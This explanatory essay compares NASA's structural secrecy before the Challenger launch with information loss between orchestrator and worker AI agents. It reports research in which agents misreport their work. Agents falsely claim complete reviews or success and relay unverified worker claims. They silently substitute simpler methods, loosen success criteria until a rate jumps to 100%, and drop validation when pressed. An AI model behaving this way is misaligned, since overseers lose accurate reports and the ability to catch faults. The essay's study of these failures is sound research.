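# Structural secrecy in handoffs between orchestrator and worker AI agents

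## Structural secrecy at NASA and the orchestrator–worker design

In the sociology of organizations, structural secrecy is the way an organization's ordinary structure (who does which job, who reports to whom, what goes into a summary) can keep the people in charge from seeing how serious a problem is, even though nobody is trying to hide it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), used the idea to help explain why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 with a flaw that engineers had been watching for years.

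A similar question now arises with AI agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a file editor or a database connection. For large jobs, developers often put one agent, the orchestrator, in charge of several others, the workers. The orchestrator divides the job, sends each worker a part and reads what comes back. It does not watch the work, so it normally learns of anything worrying a worker finds only through that worker's report, much as a NASA administrator learned about a rubber seal through a briefing. How far the comparison holds depends on the details of both arrangements.

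### What Vaughan meant by the term

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven crew members, because rubber O-rings failed to keep hot gas from escaping through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters. Gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights too. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan chose the accident because it looked like a typical case of misconduct, with managers breaking rules under pressure to launch. Documents in the National Archives, a collection of more than 200,000 papers from NASA and its contractors, changed her mind. She concluded that the managers had followed NASA's rules, even where official investigators had accused them of violations.

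She gives three reasons why nobody stopped the flights, even though the damage went on for years. First, the engineers and managers who worked on the boosters examined the damage after each flight, explained it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk, until they came to expect it. Second, NASA's "culture of production", a mixture of engineering rigor, concern for cost and schedule, and respect for procedure, made each further launch look like proper conduct. Third, structural secrecy explains why people outside the booster group, who might have overturned its judgment, did not.

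In the 1998 article, Vaughan defines structural secrecy as the way the structure of organizations, and of their relations with regulators, "impedes knowledge and understanding of activities in the workplace". *System Effects* (2005), a chapter that compares Challenger with the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, defines it more narrowly as the way "organization structure and information dependence obscured problem seriousness from people responsible for oversight". The later definition is more useful here because it requires only that overseers misjudge how serious a problem is, not that they be unaware of it. It also names a cause, information dependence, which means that reviewers can judge only what the reviewed group presents.

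### Flight Readiness Review

The process starts with size, because a large organization divides its work among units, ranks and sites, and people in one part mostly cannot see what people in another part do. Specialists also develop their own language, so an outsider who reads their documents may not recognize which sentence is alarming. Vaughan points out that sending more documents to more people can backfire, because much of the paperwork goes unread. Executive summaries reduce the reading and convey the major points, but they also "condense and omit information". The reviewer at the end of this chain has real authority but receives only a summary and a briefing, and can ask hard questions only about what they contain.

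NASA had a procedure meant to prevent this, called Flight Readiness Review, which each part of the shuttle went through before every launch. The *Report* of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) describes its four levels. At Level IV, contractors certified in writing that their hardware was ready. Project managers at NASA's centers reviewed those certifications at Level III, and the program manager in Houston reviewed the results at Level II. The associate administrator for space flight chaired the Level I conference about two weeks before launch. The reviews were adversarial, and by Vaughan's account some reviewers came from outside the work groups and were responsible only for finding flaws in the analysis.

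These critics still depended on briefings from the work groups they were criticizing, because the shuttle had 60 million component parts, far more than any reviewer could study. The booster group presented its tests and calculations, reviewers challenged the numbers, and the group defended them. The group's assessment then moved up a level and became NASA's official one. A review like this is good at catching a wrong calculation but much worse at catching a wrong assumption that the whole group shares, since nobody in the group thinks to put it on a chart. Vaughan later wrote that the review "ratified" the pattern of flying with damaged O-rings.

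The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) adds that managers' awareness of anomalies shrank from stage to stage. Presentations had to get shorter as more parts of the shuttle came together, and each level had to produce a consensus. The report is hardly independent support for Vaughan, since she largely wrote the chapter in question, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). Better support comes from a House of Representatives committee that investigated in 1986, ten years before her book on the launch. It concluded that nobody could expect these reviews to stop a flight over a design flaw that project management had already accepted.

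NASA's safety staff were no better placed, because the internal safety office depended for its money and authority on the organization it was supposed to check, and it could not run its own tests. An external panel was independent, but it inspected only occasionally, and Vaughan reports that it did not learn of problems unless NASA's engineers had already called them serious.

Despite this, "everyone at the agency knew" about the O-ring damage, in Vaughan's words, though people disagreed about the risk. Lawrence Mulloy, the manager of the booster project, answered "Everyone, sir" when the chairman of the Presidential Commission asked whom he had told about the O-rings.

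The Commission did not accept this. In July 1985, after an O-ring in a nozzle joint eroded, NASA placed a launch constraint on later flights, which meant that none could launch unless someone formally waived it. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. The Level I and II officials who cleared Challenger didn't know about the constraint or the waivers, and the Commission found no mention of the O-ring problems in the "several inches of paper" from the reviews for that launch.

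Vaughan's account suggests that the facts were widely known and only the judgment was wrong, while the Commission's suggests that important facts never reached senior officials. The two accounts fit together reasonably well if these officials had long heard that O-rings eroded, but not that the erosion was bad enough for a formal constraint. The omission did not require concealment, because the Commission found that the booster managers believed they had ample margin to fly with erosion, and people tend to leave out of a summary whatever they regard as settled.

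### The night before the launch

In an agent system, a handoff is any point where one agent continues from text that another agent wrote. The discussion on the eve of the Challenger launch included similar handoffs between people, and testimony shows what went missing at each one.

On the afternoon of January 27, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah contractor that built the booster motors, learned that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F overnight. They worried that cold O-rings would not seal. A first telephone call with NASA began at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time. Judson Lovingood, the deputy shuttle project manager at NASA's Marshall center in Alabama, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, was on the same call but heard only "some questions and issues". Reinartz confirmed to the Commission that he had decided not to take the matter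 up to Level II.

The main teleconference started at 8:45 p.m. with 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida, and no video link. Thiokol's engineers, who had faxed their charts in a hurry, recommended against launching below 53°F. NASA managers found errors in the charts and pressed the engineers hard. Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The engineers could show that the forecast was outside all their experience, but they could not prove with numbers that the cold was dangerous, and nobody had plotted past damage against temperature. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, testified to the Presidential Commission that NASA asked for a reassessment, and that Thiokol in Utah then asked to leave the line to caucus.

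Thiokol muted its end of the call. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the caucus reached no consensus, so the company's managers voted without its engineers. Back on the line, the managers announced that Thiokol had reversed its recommendation and would accept the risk. Someone at Marshall asked whether anyone had anything to add, and no one spoke. The listeners in Alabama and Florida could not tell that Thiokol's engineers still objected. Vaughan notes that the engineers also did not realize that people at the other two sites had been expecting NASA to call off the launch.

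After the caucus, the company stated its position accurately but left out that the people who knew the joint best disagreed with it. A further handoff lost more, since the officials above Marshall who made the final decision heard about neither the original recommendation nor the continuing opposition. The Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. That is plausible, but nobody can check it, and the same officials had approved earlier flights with damaged O-rings.

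People still disagree about blame. The Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly, in *Ethical Decisions*, calls the caucus an unethical forum for making the decision, while Vaughan sees people following the procedures they knew. Engineers also testified that the managers' authority had intimidated them. This disagreement matters for ethics and for any attempt to apply the case to machines, which have no careers to protect. But it doesn't change what a listener at Marshall could have known when the call ended at 11:15 p.m.

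### How an orchestrator and its workers operate

A language model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. Developers call this limit the context window and measure it in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. As an agent works, the files it opens and the output of the commands it runs go into its window. The orchestrator–worker design gives each worker a separate window, so that this material doesn't take up space in the other agents' windows.

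Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* explains how this works in the company's software, which calls workers "subagents". The orchestrator starts a worker with a written task description and passes on nothing else, including its conversation and results. The worker separately loads its own standing instructions, its tools and usually a file of notes about the project. It may open dozens of files, run into errors and try again, but only its final message, the report, goes back to the orchestrator. The orchestrator may summarize the report again when it answers the person who asked for the work. The software saves a full record of what the worker saw and did in a separate file.

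Workers can have workers of their own. By default, the software allows three layers of workers below the orchestrator, with up to 20 workers running at a time. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, only the topmost worker's summary reaches the main conversation when a chain like this finishes.

Long jobs also involve compaction, in which the software replaces an agent's earlier history with a summary when its context window is nearly full. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the summary is supposed to keep design decisions and unresolved bugs and drop redundant output, and the agent continues with that summary and the five files it used most recently. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose "subtle but critical context" whose importance becomes clear only later. Workers also go through compaction, so a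 worker near the end of a long task may be writing its report from a summary of its own earlier work.

Designers have good reason to keep reports short, because models recall information less accurately as the context window fills, an effect known as context rot. Anthropic attributes this partly to the way models relate every token to every other, so that ten times as much text means a hundred times as many relations to track. A worker may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary that is often 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long. In a customer-service example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, one agent looks up an order history of more than 2,000 tokens and passes on only the 50 to 100 that the main agent needs. However, the same article reports that the multi-agent design uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for an equivalent task.

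OpenAI's *Subagents*, written for the coding agent Codex, likewise recommends that workers return summaries instead of raw output to keep the main conversation reliable. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found that many coding agents supported the pattern by March 2026, and Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends trying it first in most cases.

Not all workers start with a fresh window. Anthropic's software also offers a "fork", a worker that starts with a copy of the whole conversation, although it too returns only its final message. One Codex user complained, in a post titled *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, that workers were starting with the full history without anyone having asked for it, and that some 360 workers in a long session had used 2.6 times as much of the account's allowance as a similar number in a fresh session. This is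 one person's audit, but it shows why fresh windows are attractive.

The companies know that this design loses information. Anthropic calls the orchestrator an "information bottleneck" and writes that after several handoffs critical details are often "lost or summarized away". Elsewhere it compares a badly divided agent team to a game of telephone. These remarks deserve some weight because they come from engineers who build such systems and watch customers use them. But Anthropic gives no counts, so we can't tell how often a lost detail is a warning.

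In a hypothetical example, a company asks an orchestrator to move its customer database to a new system. The orchestrator assigns one worker to copy the data and others to adapt the programs that use it. At the end, it will decide whether to switch off the old database. The first worker copies 2 million records, compares the old and new versions, and finds 40 records whose totals do not match.

Forty mismatches in 2 million records is one in 50,000. They could be harmless rounding, or they could be the few detected cases of a fault that affects every account of a certain kind, in which case switching off the old database would destroy the only correct copy. The worker's full record has the account numbers, both sets of totals and the queries used to find the mismatches, but the orchestrator has only a report of perhaps a page.

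### Where the comparison holds

The table compares the parts of NASA's structure that mattered in Vaughan's account, and the evidence it left, with their nearest equivalents in an agent team.

| At NASA | In an agent team | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Units and sites cannot see each other's work | Each worker has its own context window | Close |
| Reviewers receive more paper than they can read | A model's recall gets worse as its window fills | Close |
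| Executive summaries and oral briefings | Short final reports | Close |
| Reviewers can challenge only what the work group presents | The orchestrator judges the report unless it goes looking for more | Close by default |
| Specialists use language that outsiders misread | Orchestrator and workers often run on the same model | Weak |
| Years of precedent make damage seem normal | New workers start without a history | Partial |
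| Rank and authority silence engineers | Workers have no job or standing to protect | None in this form |
| Investigators rebuild events from documents and testimony | The software logs every step, and anyone with access can run the task again | None |

Agents are worse off than NASA was in one respect, because an orchestrator never sees a worker's facial expressions or body language. NASA's ordinary readiness reviews took place face to face, and Vaughan counts the loss of these cues among the reasons the teleconference went badly. Some workers can send messages to other agents while they work, but a worker has to decide to write one, and it has no hesitant tone of voice that could reveal its doubts by accident.

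The entry on precedent needs a qualification, because Vaughan's account covers 1977 to 1986 and a newly started worker has no comparable history. The worker may still inherit a precedent if a notes file or compaction summary lists the 40 mismatches as a known issue. It would then receive that conclusion without the reasoning behind it. This is an inference from how the software works, and studies of NASA can't show how often it happens.

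Although a worker agent ranks below its orchestrator, it cannot fear for its career. Its training might still bias its reports toward good news, but that would be a different cause from the one at Thiokol and would need separate evidence.

In an agent team, a second agent can also test the finished work directly, without relying on the first agent's account. NASA's safety office could not check work this way. In the example, the second agent could compare the two databases. Anthropic reports that such checkers work well across many kinds of task, but that their most significant failure is declaring success after only one or two tests pass.

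The last row matters most for research. A researcher can give one orchestrator the worker's report and another the full record, then count the mistakes each one makes. Nobody could make a similar comparison for Challenger by repeating the teleconference with the engineers' objection read aloud. Models vary from run to run, so the experiment needs many repetitions, but these are easy to run. The analogy with NASA suggests where to look for structural secrecy in agent teams, and experiments like this can measure whether it occurs.

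### Can anything be secret if everything is logged?

One might object that "secrecy" is the wrong word for a system that records everything. In Anthropic's software, the workers' transcripts survive even when the orchestrator compacts its history. The orchestrator can also reopen most finished workers, with their memory of the job intact, and ask them questions. OpenAI lets users inspect each worker's thread.

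Structural secrecy, as Vaughan describes it, can occur even when the relevant information is on record. NASA produced so much paper that her research drew on more than 200,000 documents. After the Challenger accident, two investigators who were not engineers used existing flight data to show that cold and O-ring damage went together, but the people with authority had worked from briefings. An orchestrator is in the same position if nobody reads the worker's log, because it can challenge only what is in the worker's report.

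Reading all the logs would also defeat the purpose of the design. If 20 workers use 50,000 tokens each, their full logs total a million tokens, while 20 reports of 1,500 tokens total 30,000. The orchestrator could use far fewer tokens by reading one log or asking one worker a question, but it needs a reason to pick that worker, and the reason normally has to come from the worker's report. If the copying worker's report doesn't mention the 40 records, or mentions them in a way that raises no concern, the orchestrator has no more reason to check that worker than any other.

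The objection is right that logs make this kind of dependence curable. A person who suspects trouble can search the transcripts for every comparison that failed, and a program can run the same search before anyone suspects trouble. Investigators of the Thiokol caucus had to rely on what the participants remembered and were willing to say. But Claude Code deletes workers' transcripts after 30 days by default, so unless someone has changed that setting, the list of 40 accounts will already be gone if a customer first complains about a wrong balance in the sixth week.

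## How the orchestrator's task description decides what a worker reports

A new worker knows little about the larger job beyond its task description, so the description can keep an anomaly (an observation that doesn't fit what the task or plan assumed) out of the report in two ways. It can omit a fact the worker needs to see that something is wrong. It can also set so narrow a scope that the worker sees the problem but leaves it out because nobody asked about it.

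A clean report doesn't show the orchestrator why a worker left out a problem, but the worker's full record can help distinguish three cases. In the first, the worker never looks for the problem. For example, if the task description only requires matching record counts, a worker copying a database has no reason to compare totals. In the second, the worker has the mismatched totals in its context window but doesn't notice them. In the third, it notices the mismatch but decides that it is outside its assignment. These cases need different remedies. An instruction to compare totals won't help if the worker has already compared them and decided that the mismatch isn't part of its job.

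### What orchestrators leave out

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest count of context lost between orchestrator and worker, although it was designed to test how well language models build AI agents for businesses. In its test software, an orchestrator interviews a simulated customer and then delegates the programming to a worker, which sees only the orchestrator's written instructions and the files in a shared workspace. Some of the finished agents receive documents as attachments, which they can open only by using the exact field name "file_data". The orchestrator has this name in its own instructions, but if it drops the name when paraphrasing them, the worker cannot recover it.

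This loss is unusually easy to count because a program can search for a field name. Srivastava and colleagues record a handoff loss, in a narrow sense, when the orchestrator had the name but never included it in a message to the worker. They distinguish this from an elicitation gap, where the orchestrator never obtained the detail, and from an implementation error, where the worker had the detail but still got the code wrong.

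They found handoff losses in 29 of 292 builds, about 10%. Of these, 24 occurred in one task, compliance review, in which the finished agent checks a contract against company rules. On a scale from 0 to 1, compliance builds with a handoff loss averaged 0.18, and those without one averaged 0.44. In one compliance build with a loss, the orchestrator had written that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The worker's program tried three plausible field names, all wrong, so it never read the contract. The build still scored 0.37, not far below the average for builds without a loss. Someone who saw only that score would probably take the agent for a mediocre reviewer and miss that it had never read a contract.

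The gap between 0.18 and 0.44 may overstate the harm, because weaker models lost the name more often and presumably also build worse agents. GPT-OSS-120B lost it in 8 of its 18 builds with attachments, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in 4 each, and Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 in none. But the 10% is a lower bound even for field names, and Srivastava and colleagues write that orchestrators also failed to pass on business rules, the customer's answers and test conditions, which are much harder to count. Most of the facts that make an anomaly look serious are of this kind. So we can't conclude that Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 pass on everything a worker needs to recognize trouble just because they never lost the name in these builds.

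An orchestrator also can't pass on requirements it never learned. The best model in the benchmark obtained 65% of the relevant requirements from the simulated customer, while human participants obtained 83%.

*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how well models write task descriptions. Each of its 110 scenarios gives a model a list of two to six roles, such as coder and reviewer, and 7 to 13 shuffled pieces of information. One piece is a distractor, typically a tip about prompt writing that may help the orchestrator but is no use to any worker. The model has to give each role the information it needs, once by listing the pieces and once by writing the task descriptions. It passes only if every role gets everything it needs and nothing else.

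The 33 commercial models passed 17% of the time on average, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed 62% of the time. Much of the failure came from telling workers too much. When listing pieces, the average model made about 2.2 misplacements per scenario. Strong models omitted relatively little. GPT-5.5 assigned 96% of the needed pieces correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 assigned 95%. Some models did worse when writing the task descriptions. Claude Sonnet 5 listed 94% of the needed pieces but included only 58% in its descriptions. Part of that drop may come from the scoring program, which looks for distinctive phrases and can miss a good paraphrase, although it agreed with human labels in 712 of 716 checked cases.

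Models often left out the shared background, which explains the project as a whole. Depending on how the scenario arranged the roles, 12% to 39% of the roles that do the work and 17% to 45% of the roles that review it did not receive this background. Reviewers went without it more often than workers in nine of the ten arrangements. A reviewer without the background can still check whether the work follows the instructions, but has little basis for noticing that the instructions don't suit the project's purpose.

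Sometimes the information went to the wrong worker. In one arrangement, one pair of agents writes a plan in one file and another pair writes the solution in a second. Models sent the instructions for these files to a role that did not own them 24% and 27% of the time. Sun and colleagues scored the task descriptions without running any workers on them, so they measured how often models mishandle context but not how much damage this causes.

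Their scoring rule counts any information a role doesn't need as an error. There are good reasons for this. For example, a coder who sees the private tests can write code that passes them without solving the problem. But what a worker needs depends on whether its job includes noticing problems. In the database example, a worker can copy 2 million records without knowing that the company will switch off the old database afterwards. The planned shutdown makes 40 mismatched totals dangerous, but an orchestrator that applied the rule strictly would probably not mention it.

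### Looking without noticing

People concentrating on a task can fail to notice something unexpected in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew and colleagues (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules, which are small abnormal growths. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, into the last of five scans. Twenty of the 24 radiologists didn't report it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it, and *Error and discrepancy in radiology* gives an average viewing time of 5.8 seconds for the images that contained it.

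*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding et al., 2024) reviews studies of serious omissions. In one, 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and 33 of them failed to report a large breast mass in the final scan. In another, surgeons and surgical trainees watched a video of an operation in which a swab had been left at the edge of the picture. Of those told to count the movements of two instruments, 8% noticed the swab, compared with 47% of those who simply watched. This comparison is the most useful one here because both groups saw the same operation but had different instructions. A narrow task doesn't make people miss everything else, though, since about 90% of both groups noticed a stray suture in the center of the picture.

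Hults and colleagues caution that many studies in this literature can't separate inattentional blindness from other kinds of oversight, partly because a participant who spots one odd object starts looking for more. In one study, radiologists who were told which organ mattered found about as many abnormalities in the other organ.

A language model doesn't direct its gaze at one part of a scan, so any similar failure in an agent would need its own explanation. The closest reports concern Agon, an automated research system that several of the *PerspectiveGap* researchers also built. Its agents plan and run experiments with little human help, in roles such as scientist, coder and auditor. *AGON* (Sun, Ren et al., 2026) describes a robotics project in which the trained control program never touched its target object in 1,280 episodes. Every episode ended with a report of normal completion, and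 the system did not detect the problem. Elsewhere, the agent kept reporting a run as valid even though videos showed objects floating in the air and grippers closing on nothing.

Sun and colleagues call this anomaly blindness. They argue that the system misses anomalies because it has no internal model of what should have happened to compare with what did. They class the failure as invisible to every agent in the system, including the auditor, and conclude that for now a human has to keep watch.

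These cases are anecdotes from the system's own developers, who don't report how many anomalies the agents did catch. In the 1,280 episodes, the agent may have read only the completion status of each episode, in which case it had no data on contact with the object to overlook. The videos are better evidence of looking without noticing, because the signs of failure were visible to the agent.

It is also unclear how much of the fault lies with the models. Agon's designers deliberately keep its role prompts short and free of specialist knowledge, which agents get from papers, project files and optional skills. An agent might have checked for contact with the object if the task description had included one more sentence saying that a successful episode requires it. Sun and colleagues may be right to attribute the failure mainly to the limits of current models, but they don't report a comparison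 with and without such a sentence. The deployments took place in the first half of 2026, and newer models may do better.

### Problems outside everyone's assignment

In Agon, agents also sometimes failed to pass on relevant information they had. When the coder ran into an obstacle, such as a training run that timed out, it sometimes substituted a simpler method without telling the scientist agent. The experiment then departed from the plan, and the scientist could find out only if someone compared the code with the plan. The coder may have treated the choice of method as its own decision, or it may have tried to deliver something that looked finished, and the paper's description fits both explanations.

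In other runs, the system responded to repeated failure by weakening the definition of success. It began accepting a tracking error of five meters, and a success rate rose from zero to 100%. No agent was responsible for checking whether the new criterion made sense. Sun and colleagues call this lack of checking between roles a "responsibility gap" and regard it as an inherent result of dividing work into roles. They say only the human scientist, who spans all the roles, can close it. This seems too strong, since an orchestrator could give one agent the original plan, the code and the results, and ask whether they are still consistent. That would use more tokens, and the *PerspectiveGap* results suggest that orchestrators often give reviewers too little background for such a check.

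A customer can also narrow the scope by asking for less checking. In a separate part of *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava and colleagues used simulated customers to pressure the agents, for example by asking them to cut corners. The agents mostly held their position when customers openly disagreed with them, but gave way in every measured attempt to make them drop validation. There were few such attempts, since only 24 tests of all kinds produced a usable result. Still, an agent that agrees to skip a check can't report any anomaly the check would have found.

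*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) describes an experiment that may help show whether the orchestrator's position makes workers less willing to speak up. Fukui ran 365 simulations with teams of five agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some teams had a visible leader, some had no leader, and others had a hidden orchestrator whose edited summaries reached the workers as automatic policy updates. Within each arrangement, some teams also received long ethical instructions. Some teams discussed an escalating ethical dilemma, while others reviewed a software specification, usually with three planted errors.

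The main result is that a "dissociation index" was about one standard deviation higher under a hidden orchestrator than under a visible leader when the agents also had the ethical instructions. The index combines the share of an agent's actions that were private monologue with counts of protective and sexual keywords. Fukui acknowledges that nobody has systematically checked whether such keyword counts measure what they are meant to. The largest difference was between the hidden orchestrator, where monologue made up 44% of actions, and its workers, where it made up 11%. But the orchestrator was instructed that the others could not see its statements directly, which may be enough to explain the monologue.

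The review task bears more directly on reporting. Scoring again relied on keywords, and it found a mention of at least one planted error in all 125 trials that had them, under every arrangement. But it also found at least one match in all 60 trials with a clean specification, so the result is only weak evidence that a hidden orchestrator did not keep its workers from reporting errors. Keywords for two of the errors, a contradiction and a security hole, appeared about four to six times as often when Fukui had planted those errors. The study was only partly preregistered, because Fukui had collected much of the data, but not analyzed it, before registering the plan.

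More importantly, these teams were assigned to find problems. A worker with a different task that comes across a problem by accident has to decide whether to mention it, and none of these experiments tests that decision. Researchers could test it fairly simply by planting an anomaly unrelated to the assigned task, varying only the task description, and comparing each worker's report with its full record. If the record shows no query that could have revealed the anomaly, the worker never looked. If the anomaly appears in a query's output but the worker never refers to it, the worker probably did not notice it. If the worker's notes mention the anomaly but its report does not, the worker noticed it and left it out. Some runs would remain ambiguous because models don't write down everything that affects their decisions.

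### A narrow and a broad task description

Suppose the orchestrator in the database example writes, "Copy the customer database to the new system and confirm that every record has arrived." The worker does so and finds the 40 mismatched totals. It can report "All 2 million records copied, none missing," which is true and fully answers the request. The worker doesn't know that the old database is about to disappear, so it may reasonably assume that someone who understands the accounts can sort out the totals later. After reading this report, the orchestrator has no reason to ask about the totals.

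Now suppose the orchestrator adds two sentences: "The company will switch off the old database once you confirm the copy. Report anything you did not expect, even if the copy succeeded." The worker then knows what depends on its answer and has permission to go beyond the question. It seems much more likely to mention the 40 records, although no experiment has measured the difference. An open request can still fail, as it did at the end of the Challenger teleconference, when someone asked for further comments and nobody spoke.

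The broader description will also bring in trivia. The same worker might report that some phone numbers contain stray spaces, that one table took longer to copy than the others, and that the new system issued a warning about an outdated setting. If 20 workers each add ten remarks like these, the orchestrator has 200 to read, and one of them is about the 40 records. A reader who gets too many false alarms can also learn to ignore the real ones.

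Radiologists face a similar problem with incidental findings, which are possible abnormalities that were not the reason for the scan. According to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, radiologists normally have to report them, even though many turn out to need no action and can cause unnecessary worry and treatment. But failing to report one that proves important is a common reason for malpractice suits.

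Naming a specific danger is more efficient than asking the worker to report everything. Hults and colleagues describe a study in which brain specialists routinely read the MRI scans of 60 patients with known lesions and missed the lesions in 21 of them. Two radiologists who were told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in 55.5 of the patients on average. An orchestrator could likewise ask for "any difference in amounts of money, however few records it affects". The worker would then list the 40 records and leave out the stray spaces. But this works only for dangers the orchestrator has thought of, and an anomaly is by definition something the plan did not assume.

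The better choice probably depends on what happens next. Two hundred one-line remarks use up a few thousand of the orchestrator's tokens and make it somewhat less accurate. That is hard to justify for a routine job that someone can easily repeat, but much easier to justify when the company is about to switch off the only correct copy of its customers' accounts.

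## Why completion reports sound better than the work

A worker may notice a problem, know that it should report it, and still describe the result too favorably. People do this too. Psychologists call the reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect. Reports also tend to grow more favorable as they pass to superiors, which is called upward distortion. Some explanations for these habits depend on fear or ambition, which agents presumably lack, but others might apply to agents too.

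### How people soften bad news

The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes how the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested this reluctance in 1970. Participants who thought they were there to compare deodorants overheard that a man named Glenn Lester should call home immediately, for either very good or very bad news. Then an actor playing Lester came in. Of the 36 participants, 35 told him there was a message. But only 26% of those with bad news told him it was bad, while 82% of those with good news told him it was good.

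The participants had nothing to do with the news and no obvious reward or punishment to expect for delivering it, so the mum effect doesn't require a career at stake. Researchers disagree about its cause. In an experiment by Charles Bond and Evan Anderson, people announced bad test results more slowly than good ones only if they believed the test-taker could see them, which suggests that they cared about how they looked. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* describes a later experiment with 309 people, which found the same reluctance whether the recipient contacted them face to face, by text message or by email. Those results fit better with a private fear of upsetting the recipient.

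In *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (2008), Dibble had 114 participants share a high, medium or low test score with a stranger. The delay before they spoke grew steadily as the score fell, so people may be eager to share good news as well as reluctant to share bad news. In recordings from another of Dibble's experiments, people questioned the test's validity only when the score was low. They reported the bad news accurately but gave the listener a reason to discount it.

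Reports can be distorted at every level of a large organization. The Decision Lab describes a 1986 study in which Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani surveyed more than 300 employees from eight ranks of a public utility. They asked about four kinds of distortion: passing on only part of the information received, stressing some parts of a message over others, withholding useful information, and changing the content. Employees who trusted their supervisors reported less distortion, and those with unclear roles reported more. Earlier research that Fulk and Mani reviewed linked distortion to hopes of promotion and to the superior's power. But the survey relied on employees' accounts of their own behavior, and it can't establish that low trust causes distortion.

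The Decision Lab also applies the mum effect to Challenger. After the accident, engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the chance of an engine failure was between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300, while the head of NASA put it at 1 in 100,000. Each level may have lowered the estimate before passing it on, but the gap doesn't prove this, because senior managers could have reached their figure another way.

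An agent has no promotion to hope for, but a narrow task description can easily leave its role unclear.

### Three ways a report can mislead

Suppose the worker in the database example has found the 40 mismatched totals. If it writes "all totals match", the report is false. If it writes "all 2 million records copied", it omits the problem. If it writes "99.998% of totals match", it gives the correct percentage but makes an unexplained fault sound like an excellent result.

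Most research on agents' reports measures false claims of success or failures to admit that work is incomplete. For example, *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu et al., 2025) defines upward deception as occurring when an agent's final report indicates success but the full record of what it did indicates failure. Formally, this is Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g), where R is the report, τ is the record, g is the goal, and Φ equals 1 if the task appears to have succeeded and 0 if it appears to have failed. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.

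This measure would miss the database worker's omission if the worker's task was only to copy the records. The copying succeeded, so both values are 1 even if the report leaves out the 40 mismatches. High rates of false success are therefore good evidence that reports are unreliable, but they don't measure how often an agent finishes its task and hides an anomaly it found.

### How often agents misreport their work

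Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, to review collections of files. One of the five scenarios was a security audit of a billing service. All the files fit in each model's context window, and the instructions asked the agent to report how it had chosen the scope of its review. A program then searched the log for text from each file and counted the file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

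Despite this lenient rule, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. They explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these incomplete runs, didn't disclose the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in the remaining fifth.

Claude Opus 5 made a false claim in 59% of its incomplete runs and admitted the gap in the rest. Grok-4.6 made false claims in only 10% of its incomplete runs, but it didn't mention the gap in 66%. An orchestrator that checks reports only for false statements would catch far more of Opus 5's misleading reports than Grok's.

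Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their gaps missed even more, 77%, but their readers at least knew the review was incomplete.

These rates probably don't apply to ordinary work. Simpler file collections didn't reliably produce the behavior, so the researchers made the collections large and spread the evidence across them. Still, nothing in the tasks was impossible, and nobody pressured the agents to claim success.

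A further experiment with six of the models is closer to the orchestrator–worker design. In 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required the agent to delegate much of the review to workers or prohibited it from doing so. Delegation raised the share of complete reviews for both the Claude and GPT models. But when a delegated review was incomplete, the final report was misleading in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. For the Claude models, incomplete reviews led to misleading reports more often with delegation than without it.

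These rates cover only the final report, so they don't separate claims that began with a worker from claims the orchestrator added. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's warning, in the system card describing Opus 5's tested behavior, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". They also note that Anthropic now measures "false completion claims" in its system cards and that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among GPT-5.6's misaligned behaviors.

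Rates are lower in everyday programming work, but still high. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. They also classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted or corrected. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, and 13% misdescribed something the agent had observed, such as the number of files in a folder.

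Often the agent had done real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Another tested a plugin with a simulated client and told the user it "should start normally", but the plugin hung as soon as the user tried it with the real client. In a third case, a delegated assessment suggested that an audio component might not be receiving sound. The final report stated as fact that the component's output contained no audio data, although the agent had not isolated the cause of the problem.

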